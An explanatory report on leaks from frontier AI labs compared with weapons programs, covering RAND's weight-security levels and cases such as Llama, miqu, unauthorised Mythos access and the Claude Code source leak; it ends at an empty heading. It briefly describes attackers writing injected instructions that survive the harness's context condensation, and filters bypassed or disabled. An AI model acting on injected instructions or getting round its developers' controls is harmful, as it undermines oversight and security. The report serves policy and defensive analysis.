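# What leaks from frontier AI labs and from classified weapons programs

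## What counts as a leak, and what do AI labs and weapons programs try to protect?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Classified weapons programs are state projects whose members commit a crime if they tell outsiders what they know. One example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Both hold information that rivals would pay or spy for, and both have lost some of it. To protect it, the labs rely on contracts, access controls and loyalty, and weapons programs add state classification, vetting and the threat of prison.

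A leak is any unauthorised transfer of protected information to an outsider, whether by deliberate disclosure, mistake or theft. It is not a leak when an executive briefs a reporter with the company's approval, or when a rival works out the same idea independently. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a borderline case. It copies abilities without access to the stronger model's files, and it uses outputs that the lab sells to customers, though often on terms that forbid this use.

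### What an AI lab has to lose

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so closed labs sell access to their best models without releasing the weights.

The research organisation RAND (2024) called the weights a lab's crown jewels because the file holds the result of expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs computing power to run the model. RAND priced this at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, though an expert might infer it from the file itself. The file's size helps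 the defender, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and a copy in progress is easier to notice. Most staff can also use a model through an interface without being able to read the whole file.

Algorithmic insights are the ideas, recipes and experimental results that let a lab train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes in this category methods for designing and training a model, methods for improving it after the main training run, and tricks for running it cheaply or well. It excludes weights, raw data and textbook knowledge. These insights matter a great deal to progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

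An insight can help a company train better models, but it doesn't give the company a working one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A company that had obtained the core of the method before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would have had no product to sell right away, and it would still have needed chips, data and engineers to train those models.

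Tacit knowledge is skill that people have and that documents do not fully convey. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the biggest atomic secret was the ingenuity and skill of American workers and managers. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, quotes his testimony. Groves said that some of the other so-called secrets were established science and not secret at all, while others were answers to hundreds of practical problems, such as how to purify metals, that another nation could solve for itself with enough money and time. He may have been flattering his American audience to some extent, but a country can still have the blueprint for a weapon and be unable to build it.

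### How weapons programs keep secrets

*Removing Knowledge*, by the historian Peter Galison, dates the start of the modern secrecy system to the Second World War. In the United States, that system rests on classification, in which officials mark information as secret and limit it to approved people. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, set three levels based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect disclosure to cause. "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. The order covered only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it barred officials from classifying anything to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so a document can remain legally classified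 after a newspaper has printed it.

To see classified material, a person needs a clearance, which is official approval after vetting. Even people with clearances don't see everything, because managers divide a project so that each person learns only what the job requires. This practice is called compartmentation, or "need to know". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces its use in American weapons research to the civilian scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee, founded in 1940. They imposed it on their own staff to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Groves then applied it strictly across the Manhattan Project.

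Nuclear information falls under a harsher rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, it covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, without anyone having to mark it, even if a private citizen who has never worked for the government thinks of it. The 1954 Act forbids people from sharing such information with anyone unauthorised, but it doesn't forbid them from thinking of it. Quist points out that someone could originate Restricted Data without having the clearance to possess it.

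The government pressed this theory in court in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It argued in its brief, which the New York Law Journal quotes, that even the writer's own original work was "classified at birth". The government has since become more cautious, and regulations from 1998 require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide personally, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, covered a process for separating isotopes with lasers.

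### How AI labs keep secrets

Labs rely mainly on confidentiality agreements that employees sign. Employees who breach them can be fired or sued, and some theft of trade secrets is a crime. Access controls limit who can open which code, documents and servers. Many employees also own a stake in the company, so they lose money if a leak helps a competitor. RAND grades the protection of model weights at five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

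California law now requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against people inside and outside the company, but it lets them choose the measures. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, though its clause on stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

No AI research is automatically classified from the moment it is created. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but this is only a proposal, and they expect it to face difficulty in court. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint on speech, which American courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's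 algorithms but probably not its weights, which would make the weights easier for the government to restrict.

Obama's order formally bars officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but no similar rule stops a lab from treating embarrassing facts as confidential. Whistleblower laws do protect some people who disclose such facts.

### One project, three losses

Suppose a lab is training a model under the code name Heron, and a reporter publishes the name and the launch date. The lab is annoyed, picks another name and changes the launch date.

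In May an engineer leaves for a competitor, taking no documents but remembering that Heron improved sharply after the team put its practice problems in a particular order. The competitor has plenty of chips and trains its next model the same way. Heron's makers see the competitor catching up but never learn why.

In July intruders working for a foreign state copy Heron's weights. They learn only a little from the file about how to build a successor, but within days they are running the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. The lab cannot change this secret as it changed the launch date, and it cannot get the copy back.

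### Kinds of information

In February 1946, the physicist Louis Ridenour illustrated two kinds of secret for the Senate. Nobody can find out what number a man is thinking of if he keeps it to himself, but others can work out without his help how much uranium-235 makes a bomb. Quist calls the first kind subjective and the second objective. A subjective secret, such as the date of an invasion, is short and anyone can understand it. Its owner can change it at the last moment, and it expires when the event happens. An objective secret is a fact of nature or a technique for exploiting one. It can keep its value for years, but competent outsiders may discover it on their own.

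Model weights don't fit neatly into either category. No rival will ever arrive at the same numbers through its own training, but one with enough money can train a different set that does much the same work.

A project's existence may itself be a secret. *Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, covers this by counting awareness that a thing exists as a form of knowing it. The article also distinguishes secrets people keep for control, because the information would let others act against them, from those they keep out of embarrassment. People mostly keep plans secret for control and often keep internal disputes secret out of embarrassment.

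A finer division into six kinds helps in comparing the two worlds:

| Kind of information | In an AI lab | In a weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| The project's existence | An unannounced model | A bomb project before its first use |
| Plans and disputes | A launch date, a quarrel among executives | An invasion date, an argument over whether to build a weapon |
| Abstract ideas | A better way to order training data | The number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases |
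| Detailed engineering | Training code and its settings | Methods for purifying metals, drawings of parts |
| Copyable files | Model weights | Hacking tools, digital archives |
| Tacit knowledge | A knack for rescuing a failing training run | The skill of machinists and chemists |

One piece of work often belongs in several rows. A training recipe can exist as code, in an internal memo and in the memory of the people who wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that each form is vulnerable to a different kind of theft.

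### Who receives it, and by what route

The recipient of a leak matters as much as its content, because the public, a competitor and a hostile state can do very different things with the same secret. A training recipe is worth a great deal to a company with a data centre and little to a hobbyist, though the hobbyist could sell it. News of a boardroom quarrel interests the public and may be of modest use to a foreign intelligence service. Anything made public also reaches competitors and hostile states, but a leak to one of them doesn't necessarily reach the public. This skews the evidence, because a secret passed quietly to one foreign service may look to its owner and to historians as if it never leaked.

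Six routes account for most losses:

- In a press leak, an insider goes to a journalist or straight to the public. The loss makes itself known.
- In an accident, someone leaves a server open, sends a file to the wrong place or talks too freely.
- A departing employee takes documents, or only a memory, to the next job.
- A spy inside the project passes secrets covertly to a rival state or firm. This is espionage, and it may stay unknown for decades.
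- In an intrusion, outsiders break into the computers or the building.
- An outside partner, such as a contractor, a supplier or an allied government, receives the information legitimately and then loses it or passes it on.

Real cases can involve more than one kind of leak. A spy may also be a departing employee, and a careless remark may end up in a newspaper. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, investigators during the project traced most of the unauthorised disclosures they uncovered to carelessness or ignorance. They still pursued every case because a careless slip might be a sign of espionage.

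For AI labs, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human contact: bribery, planted job candidates, and staff who say too much at conferences or parties. The experts also judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees and badly configured systems. These are opinions about what could happen, and a count of actual leaks might rank the routes differently.

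### What should make a secret hard to keep

Five properties look as if they ought to matter. Each is a hypothesis, and the record of actual losses may not bear it out.

A secret that fits into a sentence can leak in a phone call. Ridenour thought operational secrets had this weakness, but that scientific knowledge had some natural protection because conveying it took lengthy reports. AI research may have less of that protection. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak in casual conversation at a party.

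Some technical secrets have to be shared with many people. A few planners know the date of an invasion, but hundreds or thousands of people must know a weapon's technical details to design, make and use it. RAND makes the same point about model architecture, which researchers and engineers across a lab need for their daily work.

How easy something is to copy is separate from its size. A file of model weights is enormous, but a copy works exactly as well as the original. A machinist's skill isn't stored in a file, so someone who wanted it would have to hire the machinist.

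Some secrets are easy to rediscover. If competitors are a few months from the same idea, secrecy protects it for a few months at most. Ridenour concluded that for science a country should rely on "security by achievement", meaning that it stays ahead by letting its researchers talk freely and work fast. Rediscovery is not a leak, but it limits how much damage a leak can do, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

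Journalists find a feud between executives more interesting than a new setting for a training run, because the feud makes a good story and needs no technical explanation.

Some of these properties make a leak more likely, and others make it less likely. Model weights should be safe because they are so large, but also tempting because a copy is perfect. The risk for launch dates is even harder to predict. Quist argues that businesses can usually protect such short-lived plans themselves, because few people know them and they soon expire, and suggests this is one reason older American trade-secret doctrine did not cover them. A 1939 statement of that doctrine expressly excluded the date for "bringing out a new model". But reporters want launch dates, and a date is short enough to text to them.

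## Which AI model weights have escaped, and which have not?

Few models' weights are publicly known to have escaped. In 2024, RAND counted one known case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cited news coverage of the language models Llama, from Meta, and "miqu", from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already given copies of the weights to outsiders, which closed labs don't do with their best models. RAND's count includes no theft from a closed lab.

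### Llama

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, it matched or beat much larger models on benchmark tests. Researchers could apply for access to the weights, and those Meta approved, case by case, could download the files. OpenAI, by contrast, kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers and let people send in questions.

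The arrangement held for a week, until someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. Copies then spread by torrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on, so there is no central server to shut down. One user filed a request on Meta's public code page to have a torrent link added there.

A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would keep sharing its research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but anyone malicious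 who looked for it could get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about the precedent, because nobody knew everything such models could do and each one in wide circulation raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability.

Three months later two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little it had done to prevent this, and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They also complained that Llama would fulfill requests ChatGPT refused, such as writing a note to someone's parents from a "son" who urgently needs money.

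The senators offered modest evidence of actual misuse. They cited people who had used Llama to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca was a university project and may well have started from an approved copy of Llama. The senators wrote that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen.

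In the letter, the senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Either arrangement would have allowed much research without giving anyone a copy of the model, though some work, such as retraining it, is easier with the weights.

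In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. A commenter on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, later claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first version. That is hard to establish, because Meta had talked about "democratizing access" before the leak, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have made an open release easier to defend, since the first version's weights were already public. The release of Llama 2 removed most of the remaining value of keeping the first Llama secret.

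### miqu

The next model to leak was miqu-1-70b, which was built on Llama 2. VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded it to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted the link on 4chan that day.

Users tried to work out who had made the model. The upload's instructions for formatting a prompt matched those of Mistral's models. The machine-learning scientist Maxime Labonne suggested that the name was a contraction of "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights as shorter, less precise numbers so that it can run on cheaper computers. The model also performed suspiciously well. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks in users' first tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored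 higher. Some people suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, because it had recently released Mixtral by posting a torrent.

Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a quantised and watermarked copy of a model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers. Its training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, so it was outdated by January.

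A watermark in a model is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy. This one may have helped Mistral to confirm that the file was its own, and perhaps to trace it to one customer, but in the statement that VentureBeat quoted, the company didn't explain how it identified the source. The watermark didn't stop people from copying or running the model. Within days someone had also converted the file to an unquantised version, which doesn't restore the lost precision but makes the model easier to train further.

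The watermark also didn't help anyone get the copy back. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user proposed removing the files out of respect for Mistral. Others replied that they were already sharing the files by torrent or would upload them again. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the copy back. Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution".

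A watermark can still deter a leak if people with a copy know about it and expect to be punished. It is unclear whether the customer's employee knew, and Mensch's good-humoured response probably did little to deter others. But Mistral had little reason to be severe, because the model was out of date and its popularity was free advertising for the company's next release.

### Copies in other people's hands

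In both cases, outsiders who had received the weights legitimately seem to have leaked them. This relies on Mensch's account for miqu and is an inference for Llama, because CyberScoop did not name the leaker. The spokesperson's remark about circumventing the approval process is consistent with an approved researcher passing the files on, but also with someone applying under false pretences.

This pattern is unsurprising, because once a customer or a university has the file, the developer depends on that organisation's security and its staff's discretion. The developer can't fire those staff, and they don't own shares in it. RAND lists "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines, as one of five settings in which a lab has to protect its weights. The other four are training, research, the lab's internal use and the public service through which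 customers send queries.

Two cases are a small sample, though, and we know about them because the leakers wanted everyone to have the models. Theft from inside a lab could be more common than leaks by customers and still leave less public evidence. The specialists RAND interviewed generally agreed that a lab's insiders are a significant source of risk.

Llama and miqu were also unusual targets. Meta and Mistral both often gave models away, so a leaker could see the leak as hastening a release that was coming anyway. That excuse would be less convincing for a model that its maker considered too dangerous to publish.

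### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to such a model without obtaining its weights. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable frontier model to date. Because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, Anthropic offered it only to a group of about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their own systems first. A security lapse had already exposed details of the model before it was announced.

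A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of its announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since the announcement, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

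In August Anthropic published a risk report that described a similar incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken model weights or customer data or breached its core networks. This is probably the same incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match, but the published accounts don't say so.

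Unlike Meta with Llama, Anthropic could end the outsiders' access. When it disabled the key, they kept any answers they had saved but could no longer use the model to produce more. The access was still valuable while it lasted. According to The Next Web, the model was running without the filters that normally block requests for help with biological weapons. A patient group could also have collected answers for distillation, although that takes a large number of them. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they bring a real improvement in the copying model.

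David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. His first point is persuasive, but the second is a guess. Even if China does have access to the model, it doesn't necessarily have the weights, which labs guard separately and more strictly.

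### Why silence is weak evidence

Llama and miqu were not the current flagship models of closed labs, and the Mythos users never had the weights file. As of early December 2026, news coverage of the labs' security was still about the danger of a state stealing a flagship model's weights. For instance, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) mentions no past theft.

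This is only slightly reassuring, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and nothing goes missing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have reason to hide the theft so it could keep using the model, and a lab that discovered the theft might prefer not to tell its customers. California's reporting rule wouldn't require the lab to disclose the theft unless someone was hurt.

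Labs can learn of security failures partly by chance. In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors' access. Around the same time, the company discovered that a setting had switched off its biological-weapons filters for all contractor traffic for eleven months, along with the records of flagged messages. Neither failure exposed any weights, but Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think it was more likely to have similar problems it had not yet found.

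The size of the file might still expose a thief, as might selling the stolen model or running it on a large scale. The lack of a known case should therefore lower our estimate of how often weights have been stolen, at least by clumsy thieves, but it is very little evidence about careful ones.

### RAND's five security levels

Analysts can't tell from the record of thefts how safe the weights are, so they look at the defences. They usually measure these against the scale in RAND's 2024 report. To build it, the researchers interviewed about 30 specialists, including security staff from frontier AI companies and from government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined each level by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

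| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the defences RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, restricted access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logged access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
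| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers |

RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the attacker places on stealing the weights. SL4 is meant to stop operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop the handful that such a state prioritizes above all others. A lab might therefore be safe from a foreign intelligence service one year and exposed to it the next because its model had become more important.

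The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND also warns that strong security in one place doesn't make up for weak security in another. If a lab guards its main copy of the weights well but keeps a second copy somewhere less secure, a thief can take the second one.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. Part of the difficulty is that a lab selling access to a model has to connect it to the internet somehow, and RAND didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect a connected system from a capable and determined state.

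The upper levels are also the least certain part of the scale. The specialists mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should be authorised to access the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

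Despite these difficulties, weights are well suited to this kind of defence because a lab can gather them on a small number of guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it cannot do the same with its researchers' ideas. They expect that some labs might reasonably aim for the fourth level for weights and only the second for algorithmic insights.

### The reviews of December 2026

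Labs don't publish their own RAND security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. By Faisal's account of the article, two people familiar with the matter said that both labs were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, said they were "not even fully" at that level, which was well below what they would need against a state like China.

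The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That objection is fair for the exact rating, since an outsider can't easily see how many people have access to the weights or how many layers of security protect them.

It is a weaker reply to the larger point, which Anthropic had already conceded. In its August report, the company said that its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3, are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and said no frontier developer met the higher standard of stopping them. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so a company that excludes the sophisticated ones could well fall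 slightly below it. The August report also lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outside reader can't tell how well the controls work.

Rosen's remedies resemble the measures in the upper half of RAND's scale. They include cutting systems off from external networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive material, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Such measures could slow model development, which gives competing companies a reason to put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that the labs should "be required to do a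 lot more". Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and lend its specialists.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that labs use internally, argues that even these need, at a minimum, protection against the leading state hackers, RAND's fourth class of attacker. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least one full level below that standard. Protecting internal models matters because a lab's most capable model may be unreleased, and a thief would presumably prefer that one.

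Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. As labs rent computing power from more providers, they have to secure weights in more places, and some of those providers have less mature security than others. Better models also make attackers more capable, possibly faster than they help defenders. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive when labs check customers' identities more strictly and make distillation harder, because people who want to use a model without safeguards have fewer other ways to do it.

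## How have code and research ideas left AI labs?

Code and research ideas have left AI labs by more routes than weights have. Some losses involved files that someone copied, or published by mistake. Others involved no documents, because researchers can take ideas to a new employer and competitors can learn from a model's answers. In most cases, what left the lab is much clearer than what anyone gained from it.

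### The break-in at OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its AI systems. The hacker did not reach the computers where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the New York Times, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). An OpenAI spokesperson told Jackson that the company had found and fixed the underlying problem.

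OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they didn't tell the police because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024. Some employees had been more worried than the executives. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, to warn the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

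Nobody has published what the forum posts contained, so their value can only be guessed. A forum is a good place to look for research ideas because people there explain plainly to each other what worked and what didn't. OpenAI also had a lot to lose, since competitors were trying to catch up after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. A company with enough chips might have saved months of work by reading the relevant posts.

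A lone hacker couldn't have trained anything with the material but could have sold it to someone able to. So the executives' belief about the hacker's identity was only partly reassuring.

### The Claude Code release

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Developers install the program from npm, a public site for sharing software. Companies normally upload only the finished version of such a program, which a computer can run but people find hard to read. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that connects the finished version to the original code. According to The Hacker News, users found that the file gave them access to more than 512,000 lines of readable code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, counts roughly 1,900 files.

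The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery in a post on X that got more than 28 million views. Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then the code was on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, where users had made more than 82,000 copies.

Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake caused by human error. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. The company had already exposed the code of an early version of the same program in February 2025.

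The leaked code was for Claude Code's harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, lets it use other programs and limits what it may do. Readers learned how Claude Code keeps track of a long job although the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and how it splits work among "sub-agents". They also found unannounced features. One, called KAIROS, lets the program run in the background and fix errors without waiting for a person. Another is a set of instructions for contributing to public software projects without revealing internal Anthropic information.

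The leak didn't expose the model's weights or any customer data. A harness is also separate from the code that trains a model, so a competitor could have studied the leaked code to build a better assistant around its own model, but the code wouldn't have helped it build Claude.

That could still be fairly valuable, because some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses as algorithmic insights, and they think this type may deserve particular attention because it takes few resources to apply. A new training method is of little use without a data centre, but a small team can put a better harness around a free downloaded model. The Claude Code leak was therefore useful to thousands of people who could not have used OpenAI's forum posts.

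The leak was probably less valuable to large competitors. They already had the finished program and could watch how it behaved, and their own engineers were building similar tools. They may have saved some weeks of work and learned which features to expect.

The leak also helped attackers. The security company Straiker warned that they could now study how text moves through the program and write malicious instructions that would survive when the program condenses a long session. Other criminals exploited the public's curiosity. Zscaler, another security company, found a supposed copy of the leaked code that installed data-stealing software when people ran it.

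### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on programs that help graphics chips (GPUs) run machine learning efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

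Soon after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding then spent five months in China, where he met investors for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

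Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all the files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

On 29 December, after Ding had resigned, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. He had presented himself at an investor conference there as Zhisuan's chief executive. The staff then reviewed his network activity and found the earlier uploads. In footage from the building's entrance, they also saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China, making it look as if he was at the office. The FBI searched his home a week later, the day before he was due to fly.

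Google had therefore held some record of the uploads for up to 19 months before anyone acted on it. It already had many of the protections a security consultant would recommend. It restricted sensitive files to staff whose jobs required them, logged what employees did on its network, and used software and human analysts to check for suspicious logins. These measures made it possible to reconstruct the theft afterwards, but they didn't stop it.

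Ding took detailed engineering information, including specifications for two generations of the Tensor Processing Unit, Google's own AI chip, and for Google's GPU systems. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* also lists a custom network card and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the trade secrets in the case were model weights.

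It is harder to establish how useful the files were to Ding. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document containing much the same claim. His lawyers argued that he never used the files. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". A small startup could hardly have manufactured Google's chips from a specification. The cluster software was closer to what Zhisuan wanted to sell, and Ding's claim to know Google's methods may have helped him raise money even if nobody opened the files.

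In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government or that Ding meant to hand secrets to any official. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After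 IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

That description should worry Google more than a finding of skilled espionage would have, because a feeble thief still copied files for almost a year without being stopped. In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

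### xAI's lawsuits

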